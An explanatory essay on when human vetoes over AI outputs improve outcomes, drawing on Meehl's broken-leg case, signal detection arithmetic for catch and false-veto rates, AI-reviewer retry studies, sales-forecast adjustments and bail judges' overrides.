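# Human vetoes over AI outputs when overseers cannot recognize genuine exceptions

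## The broken leg and the human veto

A human veto over an AI system is a person's power to block what the system proposes before it takes effect. The usual reason for having one is that the system will sometimes meet a case its makers did not foresee, and a person on the spot will know better. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares how accurately experts and simple formulas forecast human behavior. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells it with numbers. A sociologist has an equation for predicting who will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives Professor X a probability of 0.84 for a Friday. If the sociologist then learns that Professor X broke a thigh bone a few days ago and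 is in a hip cast, nobody would keep the 0.84 estimate.

Psychologists call this the broken-leg case. People who dislike formulas have cited it ever since to justify overruling them. Meehl, who thought formulas usually did at least as well as experts, drew a much narrower lesson from it.

### Four properties of the cast

The cast justifies overruling the equation because four conditions happen to hold together. The cast is rare, so whoever built the equation had little reason to include it and few past cases from which to learn its effect. Anyone can see it. It is decisive, since a person in a hip cast stays home whatever their taste in films. And the equation does not already account for it.

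These properties carry over to AI outputs. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software commands) to free up space on a company server, and the agent proposes a command that deletes a folder of old log files. An hour earlier, the company's lawyers emailed the engineer an order to preserve that folder for a court case, but the agent has no access to email. This is a broken leg, and the engineer should block the command. If any one of the four properties were missing, the case for blocking would change.

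If preservation orders arrived every week, this one would still be a good reason to stop the deletion, but somebody should give the agent the list of protected folders rather than rely on an engineer to remember the order. A feature that turns up often is also less likely to make a case special. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe an example from graduate admissions in psychology at Oregon. Robyn Dawes introduced a cut-off based on grades and test scores and told the committee that it would see only applicants above the line. He then secretly included some applicants from below it who seemed to have a particular strength that their grades and scores didn't reflect. His colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission, because for each one there was somebody above the line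 with a comparable strength. But Grove and Meehl add that although each odd fact may be rare, there are so many kinds of odd fact that the cases containing one could add up to a sizable group. The rarity of each fact therefore doesn't show that good overrides must be almost nonexistent.

Suppose instead that the engineer only vaguely remembers a colleague mentioning a preservation order, possibly for a different server. The fact is no longer clear, so the veto rests on a guess. Or suppose the order is real and names the right folder, but the company's archive holds a complete copy and the lawyers need only one. The engineer is then right about the order but wrong about what follows from it.

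The engineer's reason for the veto holds up only if the fact is true and the fact, if true, makes the deletion a mistake, so the two probabilities multiply. If each is 0.7, for example, the reason holds up about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). With a hip cast, both probabilities are close to one, which is why Grove and Meehl describe the example as resting on "two near certainties." A parole board that senses a change of heart in a prisoner usually can't be nearly certain that the change is real or that it would make the prediction wrong.

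The last property fails if the agent has already read the order and checked that these logs fall outside its dates. An engineer who vetoes anyway is counting one fact twice. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the general argument. If we sort past cases into groups with identical recorded data, x, and score forecasters by their average performance, the best forecast for everyone in a group depends only on the scoring rule and q_x, the fraction of the group in which the outcome occurred. Under the Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best forecast is q_x. A person with only the same data can match that forecast but cannot beat it on average. To do better, the person needs private information, meaning relevant facts outside x that the person has and the system lacks.

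That argument is stronger for Meehl's equation than for a coding agent, because it assumes that the system has estimated q_x well from past cases that resemble the new one. A coding agent doesn't derive its proposed command from a table of past frequencies, and it may have reasoned badly from the facts it had. An engineer who can spot the bad reasoning can then be right to object, even without private information.

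### Too many broken legs

Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*. His answer was that heads should win where the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Behind this caution lay a run of studies that pitted experts against formulas on the same cases. In the 1954 book, as excerpted by Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 16 to 20 of them, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the experts or better. By 1989 Dawes, David Faust and Meehl, writing in *Science*, could put the number at nearly 100, with the formula level or ahead in virtually every one. Grove and Meehl's review covered 136 studies of health and behavior, and counted a difference only if it was about as large as the gap between 50 and 60 percent correct:

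| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 |

The eight had nothing obvious in common, neither subject nor type of expert.

In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the data the formula used plus something extra, such as an interview or a case file. The formula never used data that the experts lacked. Only the experts were in a position to find any broken legs, yet they rarely predicted more accurately than the formula.

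Grove and Meehl use this to argue that experts' broken-leg overrides tend to be wrong. When an expert and a formula make the same yes-or-no prediction, they are right or wrong together, so their accuracy can differ only because of the cases where they disagree, and in each of those exactly one is right. If d is the share of cases in which they disagree and r is the share of those in which the expert is right, the expert's accuracy minus the formula's is d(2r − 1). For example, if they disagree on 100 cases out of 1,000 and the expert is right in 40 of them, the expert makes 20 fewer correct predictions than the formula. An expert who was right in more than half of the disagreements would beat the formula overall, and experts generally do not.

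The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't fully support the conclusion. First, the 64 ties are what we would expect if departures were right about half the time and did no net harm. Second, d counts every disagreement, and many of those may have nothing to do with broken legs, as Grove and Meehl concede a page later. Experts also depart from a formula because they weight the same facts less well, or weight them differently from one day to the next, and these ordinary slips could outweigh a small number of good exceptions. If so, talking experts out of claiming exceptions would make them less accurate, since the slips would remain. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of departure. They advised that, if research supported the idea, experts should be allowed to override the formula but should set a high threshold for doing so.

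Dawes and colleagues describe research that split expert judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the inputs could reproduce, a random part, and a consistent remainder, which should include any feel for unusual combinations. Only the weighted-sum part correlated with actual outcomes. This is some evidence against experts having special insight into recorded facts, but it leaves open what they can do with facts that nobody recorded.

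Only a few early studies tested this more directly by showing people the formula's answer and letting them change it. In one that Meehl reported in 1954, fourteen counselors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviewing each for 45 minutes or more. Counselors who knew the formula's forecast tended to be less accurate than the formula, though the result was of borderline significance. In the same study, poor forecasters who were allowed to use the formula's table did as well as good ones. Dawes and colleagues describe a later experiment in which people guessed which of the candidates had won a baseball league's Most Valuable Player award. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher in the standings had won 70 percent of the time. Always following that rule would have given 14 right answers. Both people who knew baseball and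 people who didn't averaged fewer, but those who knew baseball did worse, even though they were more likely to remember who had actually won. This was apparently because they set the rule aside more often.

Meehl's example should be read with a warning that the 1989 article drew from studies of this kind. Clinicians who are free to override see too many exceptions, and their mistaken corrections outnumber their good ones. The article suggested that clinicians who overrode more sparingly might gain an advantage, but added that nobody had properly tested this. Dawes and colleagues admitted in 1993 that the evidence was thin.

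Experts did outperform models in a few medical studies, and the reason seems much like the broken leg. In one study, a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a scoring system for severity of illness. Dawes and colleagues suspect that the examination revealed useful signs that the system did not have. They also note that its successor, APACHE-III, later outperformed such judgments in predicting survival to discharge. Their general advice was that people should use their judgment to improve the model, by adding whatever they think it leaves out and checking whether that helps, rather than to correct its answers one at a time.

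### From overriding a formula to vetoing an AI

An override is any human departure from what a formula or an AI recommends. In these studies, it usually meant replacing the formula's prediction with a different one. A veto is a narrower kind of override, in which the overseer (the person who sees an AI output before it takes effect) blocks the output. A stated fallback then applies, which can be no action, another attempt by the AI, or a decision by a human.

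Meehl's example makes the fallback easy to miss, because crossing out "he will go" leaves only "he will stay at home". On the server, the fallback matters a great deal. If the engineer blocks the deletion and nobody does anything more, the disk may fill up overnight and the company's website may go down. So an exception is genuine only if the AI output is wrong and departing from it would give a better result. An apparent exception is a case that looks unusual to the overseer although the output is right. For example, a careful engineer will be tempted to block the deletion of a folder named "do not delete", even if it is left over from a project that ended years ago. A genuine exception may look ordinary, such as a folder called "old logs" that contains a link to the live customer database, when the delete command follows links.

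An engineer could approve that command for three different reasons. The approval window may show the command but not the contents of the folder, so even a careful engineer would lack the information needed to judge it. Or the window may list the link, but the engineer lacks the skill to judge the command because they don't know that this form of it follows links. Or the engineer may know this but have stopped reading, because this is the sixtieth request of the afternoon. A better display would fix only the first failure, and training would help only with the second. Fewer requests might restore attention, but they would not supply missing information. Recht warns that heavy use of mechanical rules erodes expertise and causes decision fatigue and complacency. If so, the systems people oversee can themselves wear down both skill and attention.

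The older studies provide little evidence about overseers who lack information, because their experts always had at least as much as the formula. An engineer who supervises a coding agent often has less, since the agent may have read hundreds of files before proposing the one-line command that the engineer sees. The experts seldom improved on a formula even with their fuller information, which is discouraging for overseers who have less. But those formulas had known track records on the kind of case in question, whereas an AI agent working on an unfamiliar task may make errors obvious enough for a person to catch at a glance. Only experiments with AI systems can settle how far the older findings apply to them.

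Meehl proposed a way to check in the closing paragraph of his 1954 book. When a clinician insists that "This one is different", we should find out how often he is right when he feels that way, and ignore him if the table is right more often. For a veto, that means looking at what happens both when overseers block an output and when they let one through. How well must an overseer tell wrong outputs from correct ones for vetoes to do more good than harm, given how often the AI errs and how serious each kind of mistake is? Why do people block correct outputs, which of them can recognize real exceptions, and why do they also let wrong outputs through? How does the effect of a veto change when the AI errs once in a thousand outputs instead of once in ten? Which outputs should a person be able to block, what evidence should that person see, and how can an organization find out whether its vetoes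 stop any wrong outputs? If a veto doesn't raise accuracy, are there other reasons to keep it, such as a legal duty of human oversight?

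## When a veto improves outcomes: error rates, catches and false vetoes

An engineer who reviews a coding agent's commands can mistakenly let a wrong one run or block a correct one. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites research that found people making both kinds of error with automated systems, and describes the record of human oversight as mixed. A mixed record is roughly what we should expect, because the same overseer can improve the results of one AI and worsen those of another. Some arithmetic shows when each will happen.

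### The value of a review

The error rate, p, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The overseer vetoes a share h of wrong outputs (the catch rate) and a share f of correct ones (the false-veto rate). Let B be the gain from blocking a wrong output, C the loss from blocking a correct one, and k the loss from reviewing any output. On the server, k would include the engineer's time, the delay while the agent waits, and whatever it takes to keep a person alert when errors are rare.

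The baseline is to let everything through. The overseer blocks a wrong output in a share p·h of all cases, which gains B each time, and blocks a correct one in a share (1 − p)·f, which costs C each time. In the remaining cases the output takes effect just as it would have without an overseer. The average value of the veto per case is therefore

value = p·h·B − (1 − p)·f·C − k

If we ignore k for the moment, the value is positive only when

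h/f > (1 − p)·C / (p·B)

The left side is how many times more likely the overseer is to veto a wrong output than a correct one. The right side is the odds that an output is correct, multiplied by the harm of a false veto relative to the benefit of a catch. If the stakes are equal (B = C) and the AI errs once in 20 outputs, the odds are 19 to 1, so the overseer must be more than 19 times as likely to veto a wrong output as a correct one.

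Few people are that selective. Take an overseer who catches 60 percent of wrong outputs and vetoes 10 percent of correct ones. Suppose B and C are both 1, so blocking a wrong output always leads to the right result and blocking a correct one always leads to a wrong result.

| AI's error rate | Value of the veto per case | Right results without the overseer | Right results with the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
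| 20% | +0.040 | 80% | 84% |
| 5% | −0.065 | 95% | 88.5% |
| 1% | −0.093 | 99% | 89.7% |

The overseer improves outcomes when the AI's error rate is above 1 in 7 and worsens them when it is below. The overseer is the same in every row, so the veto becomes harmful only because the AI improves. An organization could easily miss this, because its results with the overseer keep improving as the AI does (84, then 88.5, then 89.7 percent). To see the loss, it would have to compare those results with the AI working alone.

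Including the cost of review further raises the error rate above which review is worthwhile. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads fields from financial documents. If checking a field costs c, an error costs L, and a checked field still has a probability r of being wrong, then review saves money only when the chance of an error without review exceeds r + c/L. Suppose a check costs $1 and leaves 2 percent of fields wrong. If an error costs $100, review saves money when the software errs on more than 3 percent of fields. If an error costs $10, the threshold rises to 12 percent. Review can therefore be worthwhile for some fields on a page but not for others.

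This rule is simpler than the formula above because it treats r as fixed. That assumption fits a reviewer who reads each field afresh and types in what it says. If the reviewer only accepts or rejects the software's reading, the error rate after review depends on how often the software errs, so the calculation needs separate values for h and f.

### An overseer who cannot tell the difference

Suppose the overseer vetoes wrong and correct outputs equally often, so that h = f. Without the review cost, the value becomes

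value = f·[p·B − (1 − p)·C]

The expression in brackets is the value of blocking everything, which means using the fallback instead of the AI in every case. Approving everything has a value of zero. Since f is between 0 and 1, the overseer's result lies between these two values, so it can never beat the better of the two policies.

For example, if the stakes are equal and the AI errs on 5 percent of outputs, an overseer who vetoes 30 percent of outputs regardless of quality loses 0.27 per case, while approving everything loses nothing. If the AI errs on 70 percent of outputs, the same overseer gains 0.12 per case, but blocking everything gains 0.40. Approving or blocking everything also requires no review, so the overseer compares even worse once k is counted.

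Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, set a similar standard for psychological tests. They held that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. By the same standard, a veto must do better than both approving everything and blocking everything. The overseer who catches 60 percent of errors and falsely vetoes 10 percent is informative, but with equal stakes beats both policies only while the AI's error rate is between 1 in 7 and 9 in 13 (about 69 percent). Approving everything is better below that range, and blocking everything is better above it.

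We can't judge an overseer by the catch rate alone, since someone who vetoes everything catches every error. The share of correct decisions is no better a measure, since someone who approves every output unread is right 99 percent of the time if the AI has a 1 percent error rate.

### Discrimination and the threshold for vetoing

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily the person says yes. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs, treating the wrong output as the signal. They point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can determine which unfair outputs the overseer should have caught. They also give examples of features of the task, the system and the person that may affect either the ability to tell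 wrong outputs from right ones or the readiness to object.

In the standard model, a single number represents how suspicious each output seems to the overseer. These numbers form a bell curve around an average of zero for correct outputs, and a bell curve of the same width around a higher average for wrong ones. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d prime"). It measures how well the overseer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. An overseer with a d′ of 1 who saw one wrong and one correct output side by side would pick out the wrong one about 76 percent of the time. With a d′ of zero, the curves coincide, and h equals f at any veto threshold.

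The overseer vetoes any output that looks more suspicious than some threshold. Because the curves overlap, no threshold separates wrong outputs from correct ones perfectly. Lowering it catches more errors but also blocks more correct outputs. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the trade-off with mammograms. A radiologist who calls for further tests when the probability of cancer is at least 5 percent might detect 80 of every 100 cancers and falsely alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. With a cut-off of 2 percent, the figures might be 95 and 50. The d′ is nearly the same, about 1.7 and 1.6, so the second radiologist reads mammograms almost as well and mainly differs in calling for tests more readily. If 1 percent of the women have cancer, the lower cut-off produces about 200 extra false alarms for each extra cancer detected.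 Skill in reading images cannot settle whether that is a good trade, because the answer depends on how harmful missed cancers and false alarms are.

Confusing a person's ability to tell two things apart (d′) with their threshold for responding can lead to the wrong verdict on them. The encyclopedia article *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) compares two imaginary people in a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. The first identifies 84 percent of the old faces correctly and mistakes 16 percent of the new ones for old. The second identifies 98 percent of the old faces but mistakes 50 percent of the new ones for old. The first gets 84 percent of all answers right and the second only 74 percent, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Training the second person's memory would be a mistake, because the problem is their low threshold for calling a face old. The same reasoning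 applies to an overseer who blocks too many outputs.

Where should the threshold be? At any level of suspicion, a veto is worthwhile if the probability that the output is wrong, times B, exceeds the probability that it is correct, times C. That means vetoing whenever the probability of an error is above C/(B + C), which is one half if the stakes are equal. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, a handbook chapter with the same title as Wixted's article, turns this rule into a position on the scale of suspicion. In the notation used here, the best threshold, in standard deviations above the average correct output, is

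d′/2 + (1/d′)·[ln((1 − p)/p) + ln(C/B)]

The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. Rare errors push the threshold up from there, and costly errors push it down.

With a d′ of 1, an AI that errs on 1 percent of outputs, and equal stakes, an overseer does best to veto only outputs that look at least 0.5 + ln 99, or about 5.1, standard deviations more suspicious than the average correct output. Among a million outputs, of which 10,000 would be wrong, this overseer should expect to veto fewer than one. In practice the best policy is never to veto, so there is no reason to pay anyone to review.

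The overseer in the earlier table, with a catch rate of 0.6 and a false-veto rate of 0.1, has a d′ of about 1.5 and a threshold of about 1.3. When the AI's error rate falls to 5 percent, the best threshold for that overseer is about 2.7. At that threshold, the overseer would catch only one error in eight and block about 4 of every 1,000 correct outputs, for a gain of 0.003 per case instead of a loss of 0.065. The loss in the table therefore occurs because the overseer kept the same threshold as the AI improved. Raising the threshold removes the loss but adds little benefit, and a review cost of more than 0.003 per case would cancel that benefit.

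Even at an error rate of 20 percent, where this overseer's veto helps overall, the threshold for blocking is too low, and some individual vetoes do harm. The ratio h/f is 6, above the required 4, but it is an average over all the vetoes. The least suspicious outputs that the overseer blocks are only about twice as typical of wrong outputs as of correct ones. Approving those would raise the veto's value from 0.040 to about 0.051.

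People may not find the right threshold by themselves. According to Landy, the evidence suggests that human observers are poorly equipped to choose one when the probability of what they are looking for is far from 50%, as it is for wrong outputs from a good AI.

The figure of 5.1 is also somewhat doubtful. Wixted notes that real data often depart from the model's two equally wide bell curves, and a small departure makes a large difference in the tails. The curves also almost rule out unmistakable exceptions like Meehl's broken leg. With a d′ of 1, evidence that is a thousand times as likely to accompany a wrong output as a correct one is rare enough to ignore, although a clear preservation order that the agent never saw might well be such evidence. Suppose that one wrong output in 20 carries an unmistakable sign of this kind, and that the overseer vetoes only on seeing one. This is close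 to Meehl's advice to override only when the case is as clear as a hip cast. The catch rate is only 0.05, but at an error rate of 1 percent and equal stakes, the veto still improves outcomes before review costs if the overseer misreads fewer than about 1 in 2,000 correct outputs as carrying the sign.

### When a missed error costs far more than a false veto

It is convenient to assume that false alarms and misses are equally serious, but this is often wrong. Landy gives the example of an airport baggage screener. A false alarm leads to a closer search and an annoyed passenger, whereas a miss may let a bomb onto a plane. This difference favors a low threshold for raising an alarm, but the rarity of bombs favors a high one.

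The formula shows how the two pressures balance. The table varies only the stakes. The overseer still has a modest d′ of 1, and the AI still errs on 1 percent of outputs. The last column gives the total value over 10,000 outputs, before review costs, in units of the loss from one false veto.

| Gain from a catch ÷ cost of a false veto (B/C) | Best threshold | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Value over 10,000 outputs |
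|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.00002 | 0.0000002 | about 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.04 | 0.003 | about +11 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.31 | about +3,860 |

When blocking a wrong output does 100 times as much good as a false veto does harm, the overseer should veto nearly a third of all outputs. Of the 10,000 outputs, 100 are wrong, and the overseer blocks about 70 of them. The overseer also blocks about 3,090 of the 9,900 correct outputs. If each false veto counts as a loss of 1, the correct vetoes gain about 7,000 and the false ones lose about 3,090. About 98 percent of the vetoes hit correct outputs, but the net gain is still about 3,910, compared with 100 for blocking everything and zero for approving everything.

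The threshold drops so far because, under the probability rule, a veto at these stakes is worthwhile whenever the chance of an error exceeds 1 in 101. The average output already has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, so the overseer should block any output that shows even slight signs of being wrong.

Medical screening works in much the same way. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* uses a problem in which 1 percent of the women screened have breast cancer, the mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers, and 9.6 percent of women without cancer test positive. Only about 7.8 percent of the women who test positive have cancer. The problem comes from a study by Eddy, which showed that even physicians often can't combine such figures correctly. A manager who saw that 98 percent of an overseer's vetoes were mistaken might make a similar error and conclude that the overseer was incompetent.

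But high stakes don't justify every veto. If B/C is 10 instead of 100, the same overseer should veto about 3 outputs in 1,000, and the total gain is so small that almost any effort spent on review would cancel it. People could easily disagree tenfold about the stakes of a server command, since deleting a temporary file and deleting the only copy of a customer database look similar on the screen. An overseer who treats every command like the database deletion will block far too many.

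High stakes also can't make up for an overseer's inability to tell good outputs from bad ones. If h equals f, the best policy is either to approve everything or to block everything, whatever the values of B and C. Raising B only makes blocking everything more likely to be the right choice.

### A bad fallback

Blocking a wrong output improves the outcome only if the fallback is better, which we have assumed so far. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides human oversight into monitoring, which it treats as a signal detection task, and intervention, which requires the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or change what the system does. The rates h and f describe monitoring, while B and C depend heavily on intervention. An overseer with excellent judgment may have no useful way to act on it. On the server, where a veto can bring the website down, B can even be negative, in which case a person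 who vetoed every flawed command would do more damage than one who vetoed none of them.

A common fallback is to have the AI try again. If the stakes are equal, B is then the chance that a retry turns a wrong answer into a right one, and C is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both, using AI models as reviewers. One model attempted 100 math olympiad problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution without knowing the correct answer, and the first model used the reviewer's criticism to revise each rejected solution once. The reviewer was the same model in one condition and a mid-sized model from a different developer in another.

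| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-veto rate | Wrong answers rejected, then fixed | Right answers rejected, then spoiled | Right answers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 0.85 | 0.35 | 9 of 41 | 3 of 18 | 58 |
| Different model | 0.56 | 0.02 | 12 of 27 | 0 of 1 | 64 |

If every rejected wrong answer had become right and every rejected right answer had become wrong, the final scores would have been 75 and 78. The actual gains of 6 and 12 points were far smaller than this would imply, mainly because most retries of wrong answers produced the same wrong answer or a new one.

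The self-reviewing model was also quite lucky. It rejected 18 right answers, but in 15 of those cases the first model repeated its answer. If all 18 rejections had spoiled the answer, the final score would have been 43, lower than with no review. Tanveer concludes that a low rate of damage can hide a poor reviewer. Similarly, if a human overseer's objections rarely change the AI's answers, the false vetoes could look harmless until somebody deploys a model that changes its answers more readily.

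In this small pilot, only the 12-point gain was statistically significant, and the difference between the two reviewers' final scores could easily be due to chance. A third, much weaker reviewer rejected only two solutions and changed none of the final answers, though it doubled the computation.

Larger comparisons also suggest that a retry is often a weak fallback. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined what AI models did after they or other models had detected a real error. The replacement answer was wrong more than half the time for nearly every combination of model and test, and at worst about 94 percent of the time. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models reconsidered their own answers to questions with objectively right answers. Each revised its wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as its right ones, yet accuracy hardly changed. Somebody who looked only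 at h/f would have expected a clear improvement. Both studies tested models correcting models. A human overseer who explains what is wrong, or who takes over the task, may do much better, but the calculation should then include that person's time.

### Skill at the task and skill at spotting the AI's errors

An overseer's h and f measure how well that person separates this particular AI's wrong outputs from its correct ones. This is a different skill from doing the task, so the person who does the task best alone may not be the best overseer.

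Suppose an AI makes yes-or-no diagnoses from X-rays and is right 95 percent of the time. A radiologist working alone is right 90 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If she vetoes every diagnosis that differs from her own, her catch rate is 0.9 and her false-veto rate is 0.1, but the final diagnosis is always hers, so accuracy drops from 95 to 90 percent. Now suppose a technician can't read X-rays but knows that the AI almost always gets images from one old scanner wrong, and that these account for half of its errors. By vetoing only those diagnoses, the technician raises accuracy to about 97.5 percent. In this example, the technician's private information about where the AI fails is more useful for vetoing than the radiologist's general skill.

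The radiologist's position would be worse still if the images that mislead the AI also tended to mislead her. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in *Beyond AI advice*, which combined 10 datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. One analysis examined cases where a person and the AI had disagreed, and a second person had judged the same case without seeing the AI's answer. The second person was right 71 percent of the time when the AI was right, but only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, even though the first person had got those cases right. A person's accuracy over all cases can therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

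Berger and colleagues followed Langer's group in treating advice-taking as signal detection, and their results allow a rough test of the break-even condition. The AI was right in 77 percent of cases. When people first disagreed with it, they kept their own answer 80 percent of the time if the AI was wrong and 66 percent if it was right, so they distinguished its errors from its correct answers only weakly (d′ of about 0.4). In every 100 cases, there were about 13 disagreements where the AI was wrong and 21 where it was right. By keeping their own answers, people avoided about 10 errors and rejected about 14 correct answers. On these averages, they would have done better to adopt the AI's answer every time. That doesn't hold for every dataset, since in some, people with AI advice were more accurate than the AI alone. For some datasets, the researchers had to infer how often people changed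 their minds by comparing separate groups with and without advice.

In the five datasets where the same people worked both with and without advice, those who were more accurate alone were also more accurate with the AI's help. But when Berger and colleagues applied their signal detection model separately to the strongest, middle and weakest performers, they found no systematic difference in how the strongest and weakest used the advice.

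Discrimination also depends on the information the AI provides about its own reliability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a signal detection model to show that people can make better decisions with a less accurate AI if its confidence scores better separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The value formula gives the same result. Suppose one AI errs on 10 percent of outputs, but its confidence scores allow the overseer to catch 60 percent of the errors while blocking only 2 percent of correct outputs. If every blocked error ends in the right result and every false veto in a wrong one, 94.2 percent of final results are right. A second AI errs on only 7 percent of outputs, but the overseer cannot tell which ones. The overseer can then do no better than approve everything, which makes 93 percent of final results right.

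## Why overseers veto correct outputs, and who recognizes real exceptions

In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who disagreed with an AI kept their own answers more often than they should have. Sales forecasting is a good place to look for the reasons because companies can keep the software's original forecast, the planner's revision and the actual sales, and comparing them shows whether the revision helped.

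Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software projected each product's sales from its past sales, and planners could then change the projection if, for example, they knew a promotion was coming. Fildes and Goodwin also interviewed the planners and sat in on the meetings where managers discussed changes.

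### Planners who adjusted too often

Fildes and Goodwin report that planners adjusted 75 percent of forecasts on average, but this figure describes the three manufacturers better than the whole collection. In *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a longer paper on the same research, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) report that the manufacturers' planners changed between 61 and 92 percent of forecasts, while the retailer's changed only 8 to 14 percent. Most of the data came from the retailer, so the overall share was 19 percent. The retailer's four forecasters had to produce over 26,000 forecasts a week, so they may have made few changes more because of their workload than good judgment.

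At the manufacturers, the adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. That is a small return on a lot of work (the drug company alone held 17 review meetings a month), and the average conceals large differences between kinds of adjustment. Fildes and colleagues counted how often planners moved a forecast in the right direction, meaning toward the sales that actually followed:

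| Manufacturers' adjustments | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% right direction | 74% right direction |
| Downward | 63% right direction | 79% right direction |

The smaller upward changes were hardly better than coin tosses. Fildes and Goodwin think large changes did better because planners mostly make them when they have solid information, since a planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if sales don't rise. Many of the small changes looked like they were made to show that somebody had done some work. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they review first, then get tired and accept the rest.

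More than a third of the manufacturers' upward changes went in the wrong direction, as did 28 percent of the downward ones. The upward mistakes also added more error, raising the percentage error by 44 points on average, compared with 11 for the downward mistakes. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had let planners lower forecasts but never raise them, the adjustments would have cut the average error by over 20 points instead of 3.6. Among the forecasts that planners raised, the median error fell slightly, from 20 to 18 percent, but the average error rose from 29 to 40 percent because a minority of very bad increases outweighed many mildly useful ones.

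A planner who has only a weak reason can limit the harm by making a small change, but an overseer with a veto can't. An engineer who blocks a server command on a vague suspicion stops it as completely as one who has the lawyers' order, and the two vetoes look identical in the log.

Fildes and Goodwin name three main causes of the excess. The first is that people can explain almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. A planner may say that sales rose because customers were stocking up before a price increase, and that they didn't rise before the previous year's increase because high interest rates put customers off. Somebody who always has an explanation will be too confident about what comes next. The second cause is the illusion of control. Adjusting forecasts feels like a skill, and with most skills more effort brings better results, so planners come to believe that they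 can predict random movements. The third is optimism, which planners may pick up from enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing, and which would explain why upward adjustments did so much worse than downward ones.

The company data fit these explanations but can't prove them, since nobody varied the planners' optimism or sense of control. The researchers tested one rival explanation, that planners were right about promotions but wrong about when the effect would arrive. If so, an upward change that was wrong one month should have been right the next. But when planners raised a forecast again right after a change in the wrong direction, they were wrong 43 percent of the time. Fildes and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which people adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, apparently because they saw patterns in noise. In one experiment, people kept adjusting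 even while a display showed that their changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money.

In the planners' defense, the software was often poor. At the retailer, assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's was more accurate than either the software or the planners. The companies were partly to blame. Some gave the software only the last six months of sales because they thought older data no longer mattered, and then had to correct the resulting forecasts. An overseer who often overrides a weak system may be right to distrust it, even if many of the overrides are wrong.

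### An overseer with a different goal

The retailer's planners were often estimating a level of demand that sales would be unlikely to exceed, rather than predicting sales, so that the shops wouldn't run out. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme week. Judged as sales predictions, their changes at first made them look much worse than the others. On the forecasts they raised, the average error rose from 32 to 65 percent, and 83 percent of these changes were too large or in the wrong direction.

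Such changes may be sensible as stock levels, even though they are mistakes as sales forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin concluded that their own error measure was unfair to these planners. They still criticized the practice, because the planners called their figures "forecasts", which could mislead other managers, and had never decided what risk of running out was acceptable. No one had checked whether the shops ended up with too much stock or too little.

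The same confusion can inflate an overseer's false-veto rate. Suppose an engineer blocks every deletion during office hours because mistakes are harder to repair while customers are using the site. The engineer will veto many technically correct commands. The engineer and the organization need to agree on what makes a command wrong before anyone counts these as false vetoes.

### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

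Bail hearings allow a cleaner test, because the law gives judges a single aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. Judges there must release most defendants before trial while keeping pretrial misconduct low. Misconduct means missing a court date or getting arrested for a new crime.

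For every defendant, judges receive a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommends detention when the new-arrest score is 6, which happens in about 16 percent of cases. Judges may override it for any reason. They overrode it in 12 percent of the cases where it recommended release and 54 percent of those where it recommended detention, or 18 percent overall.

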